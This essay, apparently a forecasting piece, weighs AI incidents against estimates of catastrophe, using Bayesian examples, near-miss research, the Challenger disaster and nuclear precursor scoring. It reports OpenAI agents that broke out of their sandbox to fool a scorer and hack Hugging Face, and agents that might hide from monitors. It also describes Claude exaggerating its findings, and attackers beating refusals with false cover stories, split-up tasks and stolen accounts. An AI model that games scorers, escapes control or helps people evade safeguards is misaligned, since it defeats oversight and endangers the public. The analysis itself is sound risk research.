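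The last row of the table is easy to misuse. Anyone who treats a lack of detected incidents as a sign of concealment must also treat each detected incident as evidence against the claim, because on the same assumptions people would detect 0.3 incidents a year if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Conservation of expected evidence rules out becoming more worried both after years with few detected incidents and after years with many.

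Companies can reduce the uncertainty by planting known violations among their agents' records and counting how many their monitors catch. If the monitors caught nine in ten, and real incidents were as easy to find, a year with no detected incidents would lower the 40% estimate to about 7%. But companies can only plant kinds of violations that somebody has already thought of, so a high score would be least informative about an agent that had found a new way to hide.

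## Whether a near miss should reassure or alarm

A near miss is harder to interpret than a quiet year because something dangerous happened but the worst outcome did not follow. In Marginal Revolution, Cowen saw a reason to worry more in the July attack, which came sooner and was more dramatic than he might have expected. He also saw two reasons to worry less, and complained that few people were paying attention to them. A Chinese AI model that he considered inferior seemed to have done well at defending Hugging Face, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed. He thought these three points alone could not settle whether to worry more or less overall.

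### Cowen and Alexander on the July attack

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had the story of the Chinese model wrong. By his account, Hugging Face first tried the leading American models, but their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack and blocked it. The company then downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can run on their own machines. GLM-5.2 analyzed the record of the attack afterwards and explained some technical details, but did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts that praised the model's "heroic stand". Alexander points out that Hugging Face's business benefits when freely downloadable models look good.

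If that account is right, the episode is almost no evidence about whether a weaker model can hold off a stronger one. It shows that a weaker model can help people investigate, which is useful but much less reassuring. The refusals are a small reason to worry more, because a company under attack could not get help from the best models.

But Alexander goes too far when he says the intruder got what it wanted and then left. Hugging Face had to shut out the remaining agents itself.

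Alexander thought Cowen's point about harm was even worse. He compared it to a patient with early cancer taking comfort because the first symptom is a mild cough, and to a town relaxing about a hurricane warning because the first cloud brings only light rain. In his third example, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship. Cancer and hurricanes start mildly and get worse, while an air raid gives the attacker many chances to do damage. In all three cases, people already know how bad the danger can be and don't need to judge it from how it begins.

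Cowen is right that harmlessness is evidence of safety, but the hurricane example shows why it may be weak evidence. Suppose a first serious attack by AI agents would be harmless 90% of the time in a world heading for catastrophe and 98% of the time in a safe one. A harmless attack would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which would lower a 10% estimate of catastrophe to about 9.3%.

The comparison works well for ordinary cyberattacks, because there is a long record of the damage they can do. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Russian military hackers launched against Ukraine, spread around the world and cost an estimated $10 billion. One harmless break-in by AI agents should barely change anyone's view of how harmful hacking can be. There is no such record for human extinction. Weather forecasters know from thousands of storms that rain at the edge of a hurricane means worse to come,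 but Cowen and Alexander disagree about whether the July attack was the edge of a hurricane or a passing shower.

### A model with barriers

One calculation can include both sides of Cowen's list. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if AI agents get through a series of barriers, such as a sandbox, a monitoring system and another company's security team. Someone estimates a 1% chance each year that agents reach the last barrier, and a 10% chance that it then fails. The risk is 1% × 10%, or 0.1% a year.

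Agents then reach the last barrier, and it holds. The person now thinks there is a 5% chance a year that agents will get that far. They also have one more success to add to the barrier's record. If they held the 10% estimate about as firmly as if they had seen the barrier hold nine times and fail once, they have now in effect seen ten successes and one failure. (Statisticians write this as a change from Beta(9,1) to Beta(10,1).) The chance of failure falls to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and the risk becomes:

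5% × 9.1% = 0.45% a year

The risk is four and a half times as high as before, even though the barrier worked. If the person had heard that agents reached the barrier but not how it ended, their estimate would have been 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Learning that it held lowers this to 0.45%. Both of Cowen's reactions are therefore in the right direction, but on these numbers the bad news raises the estimate far more than the good news lowers it.

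The risk would have fallen if the chance of reaching the barrier had risen by less than a tenth, to below 1.1%. Other starting views give different results:

| View of the barrier and the attack | Chance of reaching the barrier | Chance that it fails | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% → 5% | 10% → 9.1% | 0.1% → 0.45% |
| Attacks were already expected, at a well-established rate | 20% → 20.8% | 10% → 9.1% | 2% → 1.9% |
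| The barrier either always works or never does | 1% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0.1% → 0% |
| The agents never really tested the barrier | 1% → 5% | 10% → 10% | 0.1% → 0.5% |
| The earlier barriers failed because of a weakness that the last one may share | 1% → 5% | 10% → 15% | 0.1% → 0.75% |

The second row assumes the person was as sure of the rate as if they had seen 20 attacks in 100 years, so one more attack hardly changes their estimate. People who confidently predicted the July attack may therefore have the best reason to be slightly reassured by the outcome, if the attack really tested the last barrier. In the third row, a single real test settles whether the barrier works against agents like those that tested it, but more capable agents might still get through.

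For an outcome such as mass deaths, the July attack looks most like the fourth row. The agents wanted to fool a scorer and had no reason to cause a disaster, so the lack of casualties is weak evidence of what would have stopped agents that had a reason to cause one. The fifth row is also relevant, because a company that fails to contain its agents may be just as careless about its other safeguards.

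The estimated risk can still end up lower than before the incident if people fix the fault. If new precautions cut the chance of reaching the last barrier to 0.5% a year, the risk would be about 0.05% a year, half the person's estimate before the incident.

### How people react to near misses

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people become too relaxed after a near miss. Participants judged managers whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. They rated the managers with near misses as highly as the successful ones, and higher than those who had failed, even though only chance had kept the near misses from becoming failures.

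In another experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, students operated a simulated Mars rover and earned money according to how well they did. Each day they decided what the rover should do while bad weather threatened its wheels. All the students received the same data on past failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risks.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with flood insurance, which people were less likely to buy if they had read about near misses. The effect was still strong in a second study, about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, which varied the stated probability of damage.

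A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used three settings: a household in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. Participants varied in their real experience of such hazards. They took fewer precautions when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon later called the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable" in *Close encounters*.

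*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) examines why a near miss can make people less cautious. Three groups were given hurricane scenarios. One group read about a near miss that did no damage, another about a near miss with obvious signs of harm, and the third about no near miss. The first group was the least likely to take precautions. Its members were no more willing to take risks in general than the others, but they were more optimistic.

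The participants in these experiments made a real error, because they had the relevant statistics. If you know that a storm has a 10% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, the chance is still 10% in the fourth storm after the rover survives three. Nobody has figures like that for AI agents. Someone who starts with an uncertain estimate of 10%, as in the barrier model, should lower it to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, after three real tests without a failure. A little reassurance is then correct, but only as much as the record supports.

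The experiments also mostly used imagined situations, and people facing a real storm may behave differently. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina residents, many of whom evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

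The July attack is a resilient near miss if described as "nobody was harmed" and a vulnerable one if described as "the agents got the keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts." Both descriptions are true, so someone whose forecast depends heavily on which one they read first is responding to the wording. The experiments do not show that the alarming description leads to an accurate estimate.

### Faults that the space shuttle survived

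The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had found scorched or worn O-rings after several earlier flights. Each of those flights returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

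The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, attacked this reasoning. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Any erosion showed that something was happening that the engineers did not understand, so they could not assume it would stop at a third the next time.

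The damaged rings also contained evidence that the engineers overlooked. On the night before the launch, they discussed whether cold weather made the problem worse. They looked only at flights with damage and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred on both cool and warm days. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed a pattern, since all four flights with joints at about 17°C or colder had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 flights at about 19°C or warmer. The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was around freezing. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later estimated from the data available that night that the joints had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at that temperature.

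Counting disasters would not have revealed this, since the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, there is a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record could not show that the engineers were wrong. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

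The second was *Columbia*, in 2003. Foam from its fuel tank hit the wing during launch, and the damaged wing broke up during re-entry. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem.

OpenAI's response to its agents' message boards looks similar, because staff saw the early signs and let the work continue. The boards, like the shuttle's worn O-rings, showed that the system was not working as its designers intended. Surviving earlier incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for AI, because the next model is usually more capable, while the shuttle had much the same joints on every flight.

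Tinsley argues that organisations often fail to learn from the near misses that come before a disaster, and blames basic psychology as well as bad leadership. But examples such as *Challenger* show only that a near miss can come before a disaster, not how often one does, because investigators search for missed warnings after a disaster and seldom after the many faults that lead to nothing.

Leaders can make the error less common. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen and others, which found that people at NASA were more likely to recognise near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project.

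### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method that does not depend on how anyone describes an event. Since 1979 it has estimated how close individual events at American nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The law requires plant operators to report certain faults and shutdowns. A national laboratory screens these reports, usually 100 to 200 a year, and discards about 85% of them.
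2. An analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, which covers the ways its equipment could fail and lead to core damage, and changes it to match what happened.
3. The model gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. The analyst allows for repairs and other steps the plant's staff could have taken.
4. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the result is high enough, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

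For a fault that went unnoticed and didn't cause a shutdown, the analyst calculates how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports significant precursors to Congress.

A simplified example shows how this takes luck out of the judgement. A nuclear plant loses its outside power supply. Two diesel generators should take over, each with a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, a steam-driven pump with a 10% chance of failing can still cool the core. The probability of core damage is 5% × 5% × 10%, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator is already out for repairs, the probability is 5% × 10%, or 1 in 200. The other generator may start in both cases, and nobody is hurt, but core damage was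 20 times more likely in the second.

One cause, such as bad fuel, may also stop both generators. If the chance of that is 1%, the first result rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 800.

The worst event of this century on the NRC's list happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Together with other faults at the plant, the hole put the probability of core damage at about 1 in 170. Nobody was harmed either, but a method that scored the event as a success would have been badly wrong.

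The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Those two were on average about 67 times as serious as the others, so a simple count would hide most of what regulators need to know.

Adding the probabilities together also gives a rough estimate of the yearly risk without waiting for an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose was always to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants. Ten events in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, would imply about a 1% chance of core damage that year.

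### What AI would need

A similar calculation for AI would first need a definite outcome to use in place of core damage. "Catastrophe" is too distant and too vague. An intermediate event would be better, such as agents keeping hidden control of a developer's systems for a month. Core damage is also an intermediate event, since it can happen without killing anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

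Regulators would also need near-miss reports from every large developer, and a map of each developer's barriers with a measured failure rate for each barrier. A developer can measure some of these rates by simulating the situation an agent was in just before an incident and running the agent thousands of times to see how often the result is worse. Nuclear engineers cannot do that with a real plant. The simulation must be convincing, though, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

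The hardest part is that an agent, unlike a generator, may search for gaps in its sandbox until it finds one. A barrier's failure rate therefore depends on which model is behind it and how long the model keeps trying, and developers would have to measure it again for each new model. The list of possible routes is also less complete for AI than for nuclear plants. The NRC found no new ways for components to fail in ten years of precursors, while OpenAI's agents escaped through several flaws nobody had known about.

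Suppose an analyst tried to estimate the chance that the change one agent drafted to Hugging Face's private source code in July would have led to a catastrophe. The analyst guesses that there was a 10% chance that the agents would submit the change, a 20% chance that reviewers would then miss it, and a 1% chance that it would then cause $100 billion of damage. Multiplying these guesses gives 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. But if each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be from about 1 in 135,000 to about 1 in 185.

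That range is too wide for anyone to judge how alarmed to be, but the analyst can narrow it one step at a time. For example, Hugging Face could submit harmless faulty changes to its own reviewers and count how many they approve.

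## What misuse by criminals and states shows

When a criminal or a spy uses AI to attack someone, a person has chosen the aim, so we learn little about whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own. By contrast, nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Criminals and spies also broke into computers long before language models existed, so a forecast should focus on how much more harm they can do with AI than without it.

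A rough estimate of the harm in a year multiplies four numbers:

harm = people who want to cause it × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The total is $100 million a year. AI then lets each criminal make 30 attempts a year, but defenders adapt and cut the success rate to 3%. The total rises to $180 million. AI has added $80 million of harm, although all $180 million may have come from attacks that used it.

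For the same reason, an attack that used AI is weak evidence on its own. If 80% of hackers use AI somewhere in their work, about 80% of attacks will involve it even if it adds nothing. A case is informative when the attackers did something they could not have done without AI, or could have done only with much more effort or money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this added capability "uplift" and treats the speed, scale and depth of an attack as signs of it.

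The attackers' aims also limit what a case can show about catastrophe. Most criminals want money and most spies want information, and neither group gains much from mass death. Few people want to kill on that scale, but a single successful attack by one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Almost everything public about GTG-1002, a Chinese state group, comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four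 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review.

Anthropic's figure of 80–90% automation is the share of the work that Claude did, which is different from uplift. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a similar estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. But he also said that people did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude.

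Ordinary hacking tools also automate a lot of work. If they would have done half the work without AI, then AI reduced the human share from 50% to perhaps 15%. The same staff could then run about 3.3 times as many operations. A fall from 100% would imply 6.7 times as many.

Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the real figure. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, complained that the company had not shown which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the report contained no technical traces for others to check, and that defenders could already detect the techniques. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Another critic, Daniel Card, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. That charge is hard to reconcile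 with Anthropic's admission that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

Even if Klein is right, the work of ten hackers is a small gain for a Chinese state agency, which can hire ten more, but it would be a very large gain for one person working alone. The campaign therefore matters most as a sign of what attackers with fewer resources might soon do.

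### Attackers with fewer resources

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered the campaign. Cybersecurity Dive reports that nine agencies were breached, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reports at least ten, with more than 150 gigabytes of data stolen. Digital Spirits reports that around 75% of the work was automated and that the attacker took hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and domestic violence victims.

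According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Gambit brought in Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, to examine the attempt on the water utility in Monterrey. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude planned its route to the industrial equipment although nobody had given it specialist background. If the attackers lacked that knowledge themselves, Claude supplied expertise as well as labour. This is better evidence of uplift than GTG-1002. But the attempt failed, and someone who reaches a control system still has to know how to do damage with it.

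The strongest claim of automation concerns JadePuffer, an attacker that the cloud security company Sysdig named and reported in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent's code was full of explanations of its choices, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. The agent also diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. Together, these are good evidence that AI carried out the technical steps.

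They are weaker evidence that the agent needed no human help. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the password for the main target. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel argues that an unskilled person directed the agent. The attack scrambled the victim's data without saving the key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. Walton also says the attacker gave no bitcoin address, but Clark found one in the ransom note. That address appears as an example in bitcoin's documentation, so the AI may have copied it from there.

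Someone with little skill may therefore have destroyed an organisation's data without being able to profit from it. That is worrying if the aim is destruction, but less so when compared with earlier attacks. The agent used no new techniques and exploited old flaws that the owner had not fixed. Clark also mentions earlier ransom campaigns against similar databases, some with thousands of victims. The agent's main advantage over a fixed script was that it could adapt when a step failed. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* notes that most of the available information comes from Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks.

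Anthropic's 2026 report has a clearer example of what one person can do. A French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine to look up the movement's supporters in stolen records. In another case, Russian spies set up AI agents that rebuilt the spies' malware whenever security products began to detect it. If that works reliably, defenders gain less from adapting. Microsoft had separately described the spies' attacks through hotel wifi, which supports part of the account but not the claims about AI.

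Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the average success rate can't be inferred from the activist's. It also found that the methods were mostly familiar. It thinks AI has lowered the cost of an attack without changing the potential payoff much, which makes smaller targets worth attacking. This would lead to many more attacks, but the worst one would not necessarily be more severe. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor measure of danger.

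A larger sample suggests that uplift is growing. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. The scores combine the user's intent and skill, Claude's contribution, and actual or potential consequences, so they do not measure harm done. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users were still preparing attacks, and only 54 used Claude to move through a network they had broken into.

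### What the losses show

If AI has made criminals much more effective, their victims should be losing more money. The Forecasting Research Institute cites losses reported to the FBI of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

The earlier trend makes that hard to defend. The FBI's figure for 2019 was $3.5 billion, so reported losses almost tripled in the three years before ChatGPT and only doubled in the three years after. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025. The $9 billion shortfall doesn't show that AI prevented crime, either. The pandemic moved much of daily life online, cryptocurrency made stolen money easier to move, and the share of victims who report to the FBI may have changed, so nobody knows what losses would have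 been without AI.

The break-ins described above also account for little of the total, because more than four fifths of the losses reported in 2024 came from fraud. AI's contribution to fraud is easier to see in the work it replaces. Anthropic found a Chinese company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These characters sent about 2.4 million messages over two weeks in April 2026. Without AI, the company would have needed about 170 people, each writing 1,000 messages a day. But Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost, and gangs that run romance scams already had large staffs.

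More output does not always cause more harm. Anthropic also describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Hardly any real readers responded to the articles that investigators identified.

Even if AI caused the whole rise in reported losses since 2022, it would account for less than $11 billion a year, divided among a very large number of victims. The Forecasting Research Institute's lower threshold counts only single events, so these losses would not reach it. The Monterrey case is more relevant to that threshold than the fraud figures, because a successful attack on a water supply could hurt many people at once.

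### Biological weapons

A biological attack is one of the few ways in which a small group might kill enough people to reach the higher thresholds. There is no series of AI-assisted attacks to study, so researchers have to measure directly how much AI helps. In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

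Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size would usually miss a true doubling of the completion rate. On a simple calculation, the result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the rate. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should lower their estimate for the doubling from 50% to about 28%.

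Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances. Small gains could add up over a long project. If AI raised the chance of success from 50% to 70% on each of five independent tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise from 3% to 17%. The trial found no such jump in completion, though it was too small to rule one out.

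The models have improved greatly since then, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer offer that assurance for its current models, and has put stronger safeguards on them as a precaution. This is a reason to rely less on the trial, but it doesn't show that current models provide dangerous uplift.

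The trial tested beginners, while Anthropic's five published cases of possible biological misuse involve working scientists. One scientist spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using Anthropic's weaker models because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. The company judged that Claude's help was limited. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

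Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and much of the work could equally lead to vaccines or medicines. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. The cases are good evidence that scientists at institutions of concern want these models and will get round restrictions to use them, but very weak evidence that anybody is making a weapon.

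AI can add as much risk by helping a few trained groups as by helping many beginners, even if it helps each trained group less. Suppose 100 untrained people attempt a biological attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and AI makes them ten times as likely to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.009 a year. If five trained groups also try each year, each with a 1 in 500 chance, and AI doubles that chance, the expected number rises by another 0.01. These figures are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a trial that correctly measured the effect on beginners would still leave out about half of the added risk.

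### What carries over from hacking to biology

The more closely someone thinks hacking and biology are linked, the more the hacking cases should change their estimate for biology. Suppose someone is 50% confident that AI greatly helps unskilled hackers, and the cases raise that to 90%. They put the chance that AI will greatly help biological attackers at 30% if it helps hackers and 20% if it does not. Their estimate for biology rises only from 25% to 29%. With chances of 45% and 5% instead, it would rise from 25% to 41%.

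The evidence from hacking that best applies to biology is the evidence about safeguards. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by giving it a false story and small, innocent-looking tasks, and a biologist could try the same. Other hackers used stolen accounts. The operator of a platform that served virologists regained access within days of a ban, and used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public only to the extent that other models are less capable or equally well guarded. The hacking cases also show that AI can do much of the reading, planning and writing in a technical project, and biology projects involve that work too.

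JadePuffer's agent could retry a failed command within seconds at almost no cost, but a failed biology experiment can take days or weeks to repeat and uses up materials that may be hard to get. Someone also has to do the experiment by hand, and beginners often fail at steps they understand on paper. These obstacles would remain even with perfect advice from AI, although they matter less to a trained scientist with a laboratory.

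Biological weapons also differ from hacking in other ways that make them more dangerous. A company can often disconnect its servers or restore its data from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, and a new vaccine takes months at best. Defenders against hacking also learn from thousands of attacks a year, most of them survivable, while defenders against biological weapons may have very few chances to learn before an attack that kills on a large scale.

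The hacking cases should therefore raise estimates of how often people will get past AI models' safeguards, but have much less effect on estimates of whether those people could then make a weapon. A trial that gave current models to trained biologists would provide more evidence on whether people could make a weapon than another hundred ransomware attacks would.

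## Whether the early warnings were vindicated

An AI incident can be evidence about whose forecasts to trust, as well as about AI itself. Few people have time to check every step of an argument about AI takeover, so most rely on someone who has studied it longer. If the people who warned of catastrophe also foresaw the July attack, their other predictions deserve more weight, including the ones nobody can test yet.

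Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it is an open secret that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that people took the attack as proof of the warnings because they had uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful agents.

A warning deserves credit for an incident if it passes four tests:

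1. The warning came before the incident.
2. It was specific enough that it could have turned out wrong.
3. People who disagreed with the warner thought the incident less likely.
4. The warner's record still looks good when it includes the failed predictions.

The open secret that Toner describes does badly on these tests, because outsiders cannot check what developers privately expected or how likely they thought it was. Predictions of hacking skill also do badly, but for a different reason. Barry (2026) explains in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the research group Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cyber benchmarks. If warners and sceptics both expected the skill, its arrival does not favour either side's forecasts. They disagreed more about whether agents would use it without being asked.

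### Why it matters that a warning came first

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory came first. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a theory predicts evidence that it fits without having been designed to, and accommodates evidence that it was designed to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

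Patrick Maher's thought experiment about coin flips shows why most people side with Whewell. One person watches 99 flips, records the results and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now have the same theory and the same 99 flips supporting it, but almost anyone would put more trust in the second person's guess about the hundredth. Luck would produce 99 correct predictions about once in 600 billion billion billion attempts, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody can tell what it is.

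There are far fewer forecasts about AI. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a writer has a method that gets 90% of such predictions right, and that otherwise the writer gets half of them right by luck. Three correct predictions out of three should raise your estimate from 10% to about 39%. Three explanations written after the events should leave it at 10%, because a writer with no method could have produced them too.

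Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain what can go wrong with accommodation. Real data contain errors and accidents, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit those as well. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes a theory worse at predicting anything new. Hitchcock and Sober draw on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of theory will predict:

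score = log of the data's probability under the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parts

Suppose a simple theory with two adjustable parts gives the known data a log probability of −20, and an elaborate theory with eight gives it −17. The elaborate theory fits the known data better, but subtracting one point for each adjustable part gives the simple theory a score of −22 and the elaborate theory −25, so the simple theory should do better on new data.

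It is easy to overfit an explanation to the July attack. An explanation first written in September could include the impossible tasks, the message boards and the prototype's training in teamwork, and it would fit the attack perfectly but might still be useless for predicting what the next model will do. Someone who wrote ten years earlier that AI systems would cheat their scorers could not have used any of those details.

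Hitchcock and Sober think that whether a theory came before the data matters when we cannot see how somebody built the theory. They think it makes no difference if two people reach the same theory, or if we can calculate both theories' scores. John Maynard Keynes had gone further and called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a theory in advance usually have other reasons for it, and he thought those reasons explain all of prediction's apparent advantage.

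Roger White's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, compares a theorist to an archer whose aim at the truth may be good or bad. A theory's fit with the evidence is a sign of good aim unless the theorist designed the theory to fit. White thinks this holds even for someone who has read all the theorist's arguments, because we cannot fully see how reliable our own ways of reasoning are. Even people who have read the arguments for AI takeover do not know how often arguments of that kind, about machines that do not exist yet, turn out to be right. A successful prediction is some evidence of how reliable such arguments are.

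According to Dellsén, building a theory to fit existing data, known as accommodation, has the advantage that nobody can have faked the data to support the theory. People who predicted an incident, by contrast, may be tempted to describe it the way they predicted it. The outside investigators of the July attack all worked on AI risk, so it helps that Hugging Face's own logs support the main facts.

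### Scoring a warner against a sceptic

If both sides give probabilities, a likelihood ratio can compare their records. Suppose a warner gave an event a 60% chance and a sceptic gave it 20%. It happened, which favours the warner by 3 to 1. The warner gave a second event 70% and the sceptic gave it 30%, but it did not happen. The warner had allowed only a 30% chance of that result and the sceptic 70%, so it favours the sceptic by 7 to 3. The combined ratio is:

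3 × 3/7 = 9/7, or about 1.3 to 1 in the warner's favour

A reader who initially trusted the warner and the sceptic equally should give the warner's view a weight of 75% after the first event and 56% after both. If the warner puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the sceptic puts it at 1%, the reader's estimate rises from 15.5% to 22.8% after the first event, then falls to 17.3% after the second. Someone who heard only about the successful prediction would still have an estimate of 22.8%.

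Even 17.3% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that someone good at predicting incidents is equally good at predicting catastrophe. That assumption is doubtful if the two predictions rest on different arguments.

Almost anyone can look like a good forecaster if their failures are left out. Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, has an 89% chance of at least one success. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in publishing its full record. It has graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Those totals don't show whether the record is good, because that depends on how surprising each prediction was.

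A prediction that looks clear can also be hard to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January forecasts, including one that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The writer decided in the summer that this forecast had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

### Warnings from before ChatGPT

Most of the older warnings about AI had no probabilities or dates, so we can't score them exactly, but we can compare what they described with what happened.

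The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would develop certain tendencies because those tendencies help with almost any goal. His example was a robot built only to play chess. He expected that, unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for harm to people.

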